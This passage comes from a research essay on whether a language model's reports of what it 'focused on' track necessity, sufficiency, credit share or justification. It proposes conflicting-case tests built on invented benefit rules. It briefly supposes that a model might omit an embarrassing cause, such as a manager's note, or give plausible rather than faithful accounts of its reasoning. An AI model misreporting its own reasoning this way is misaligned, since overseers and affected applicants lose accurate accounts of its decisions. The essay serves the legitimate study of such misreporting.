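Attention schema theory is a contested theory of human awareness, and language models may have nothing like the schema. But Graziano's requirement seems reasonable for any system: a report can track a process only if information about the process reaches the report. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, models trained to predict the effect of removing a hint did so better for themselves than for each other, so they seem to have some information of this kind. That information is about how the answer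 depends on the hint, though, and need not come from any representation of attention.

### Four ways to fix the meaning

In ordinary usage, "focused on" can have the processing reading or any of the causal ones, and the listener often has to work out which is meant. An engineer who asks what the assistant focused on when it gave a wrong answer probably wants to find the passage to correct. An applicant who asks the same question may want a reason they can dispute. Experiments on how people pick out causes don't settle which reading people intend, since participants were asked about causes rather than focus.

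We can ask the model a more precise question. If we ask, "Which passages, if removed one at a time, would have changed your answer?", the correct reply for our prompt is C alone. This wording gives us a standard for marking the reply, but it doesn't ensure that the model follows it, and spelling out the removal test helped little in the study by Zhou and colleagues. If we instead demand the three most important passages, the model has to name both copies of the rule, so we can't treat its list as a claim that each copy mattered.

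Training labels can tie a phrase to a test more firmly. Zhou and colleagues tied "RELIED ON" to the removal test, which they describe as measuring "dependence, not internal reliance". *SelfCite* (2025) similarly rewards a model for its citations according to how the probability of its statement changes when parts of the context are removed. Its citations should therefore identify the sources that the model used, whereas an ordinary citation needs only to support the claim. Such labels give "relied on" a definite meaning within the training task, but they do less to define "focused on", which a model may have learned from millions of human sentences with no test attached.

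The remaining option is to choose the definition that best predicts the model's reports. We would score every input under each definition, then see which scores best predict the inputs that the model names. But if we always choose the definition that makes the reports look most accurate, they can hardly be wrong. We can reduce this problem by choosing the definition on one set of prompts and testing it on another. Even then, the best definition may fit badly. In the advisor task, necessity and sufficiency predicted the order of the cited factors about equally well, but neither predicted it closely.

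An auditor controls the wording of the question, so they should probably use it to set the standard, then use prediction to check whether the model's answers meet it. Someone reading an unprompted "I focused on the record" has no such standard and can only look at what similar statements have corresponded to in the past.

### A test with conflicting cases

On most prompts, several definitions pick out the same input, so a match between the model's claim and one definition is weak evidence that the model meant that one. A better test would use prompts where the definitions conflict. For example, we could write rules for an invented benefit and treat the applicant's record as a fixed part of the prompt.

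- Duplicated: two passages each state the whole rule, and either is enough.
- Jointly needed: two passages each state one condition, and the fixed part of the prompt says that there are two. The assistant answers "eligible" only if it has both.
- Saturated: the rule is an income limit of £20,000, and the applicant earns £4,000. An extra £100 would change nothing, but replacing the figure with £30,000 would change the answer. In a matching prompt, the applicant earns £19,950, so an extra £100 is enough to change it.

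Another case separates causes from justifications. In it, the record is ambiguous, and a note says the manager hopes to approve this claim. We keep the prompts where the assistant answers "eligible" with the note and "not eligible" without it.

The table shows whether a report should name each input under each reading. An input counts if it gets a substantial share of the credit, and each copy and each condition gets one half. A dash means a "small change" to the passage has no clear meaning.

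| Input | Needed | Enough | Share of credit | Small change matters | Good reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two copies | no | yes | yes | – | yes |
| One of two conditions | yes | no | yes | – | yes |
| Income of £4,000 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Income of £19,950 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Manager's note | yes | yes | yes | – | no |

Each column has a different pattern. If a model names the copies but not the separate conditions, its reports fit sufficiency. If it names both but leaves out the note, they fit the justification reading. It might instead omit the note because it is embarrassing, so we should also try a harmless cause that gives no support, such as a worked example, about another applicant, that the model imitates.

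We could test the processing reading by adding a long list of exceptions, none of which applies. Removing the list would not change the answer, so no causal reading predicts that the model will say it focused on the list. The justification reading might predict this, since the answer is supported by the fact that no exception applies.

Before scoring any reports, we would run every combination of passages several times and keep only the prompts on which the model behaves as designed. We would have to invent the rules, because a model that learned a rule in training doesn't need either copy. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, took a similar precaution by using passages that contradict what a model learned in training. In some of their prompts, two passages gave different answers, such as Ankara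 and Calgary for the headquarters of a Welsh football club, so the model's answer showed which passage it had used. Attention and integrated gradients were poor at identifying that passage. Attention also tended to favour the earlier passage, while a method that masks each token favoured the later one. Models' own reports may have similar biases, so we should swap the order of the copies.

The test must also let the model answer "none", which is the right answer under necessity when there are two copies, because neither copy is necessary. Finally, we would repeat the test with "needed" and "was enough" in place of "focused on". If the pattern of answers is the same for all three phrases, the model is not distinguishing between them.

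### What if it means nothing definite?

The test might find no stable pattern. When Pawar and colleagues let models name the factors in the advisor task themselves, 93% of the positions in the top three changed between repeated runs, compared with 24% when the models chose from a fixed list. Some of these changes only replaced one name with another, such as "wealth" for "assets". But if a model names the copies under one phrasing and omits them under an equivalent one, there may be no fact about which definition its answers use.

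Even a vague statement can be false. If the assistant says that it focused on the passage about parking at the benefits office, the statement is false on all the causal readings and as a justification. When the rule is an income limit and the applicant earns £19,950, "I focused on the income" is true on all of them. A reader who doesn't know which reading the model means can still rely on the statement if it is true on every reading that matters to their decision. In our original prompt, a reader who needs to know whether the record was enough can't rely on the model's statement that it focused on the record.

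### What if it is guessing?

A model that says it "focused on" something might be naming whatever a sensible person would expect to matter. This objection concerns the evidence for the report, not its meaning. Someone who guesses that it will rain still means something definite and may be right. How much the objection matters depends on the reader's purpose. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, which describe what led to the prediction. An applicant who wants a reason to dispute may need only a plausible explanation, but an engineer looking for the cause of an error needs a faithful one.

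Most of the proposed test can't detect guessing. Anyone who reads the prompt can see that the second copy of the rule is redundant, so a model could give the right report without any information about its own processing. Cases like this help show what the model's words mean, but we need other cases to find out whether it has any special knowledge of itself.

Among prompts where the assistant saw the manager's note and answered "eligible", some answers depended on the note and others would have been the same without it. Someone who sees only the prompt and the answer has to guess whether the note made a difference. We could train a second model to make that guess, as Zhou and colleagues did with user suggestions, and then check whether the assistant's reports improve on it. If the reports add nothing to the second model's guesses, an operator could use the guesses instead and lose no information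 about what the assistant used.
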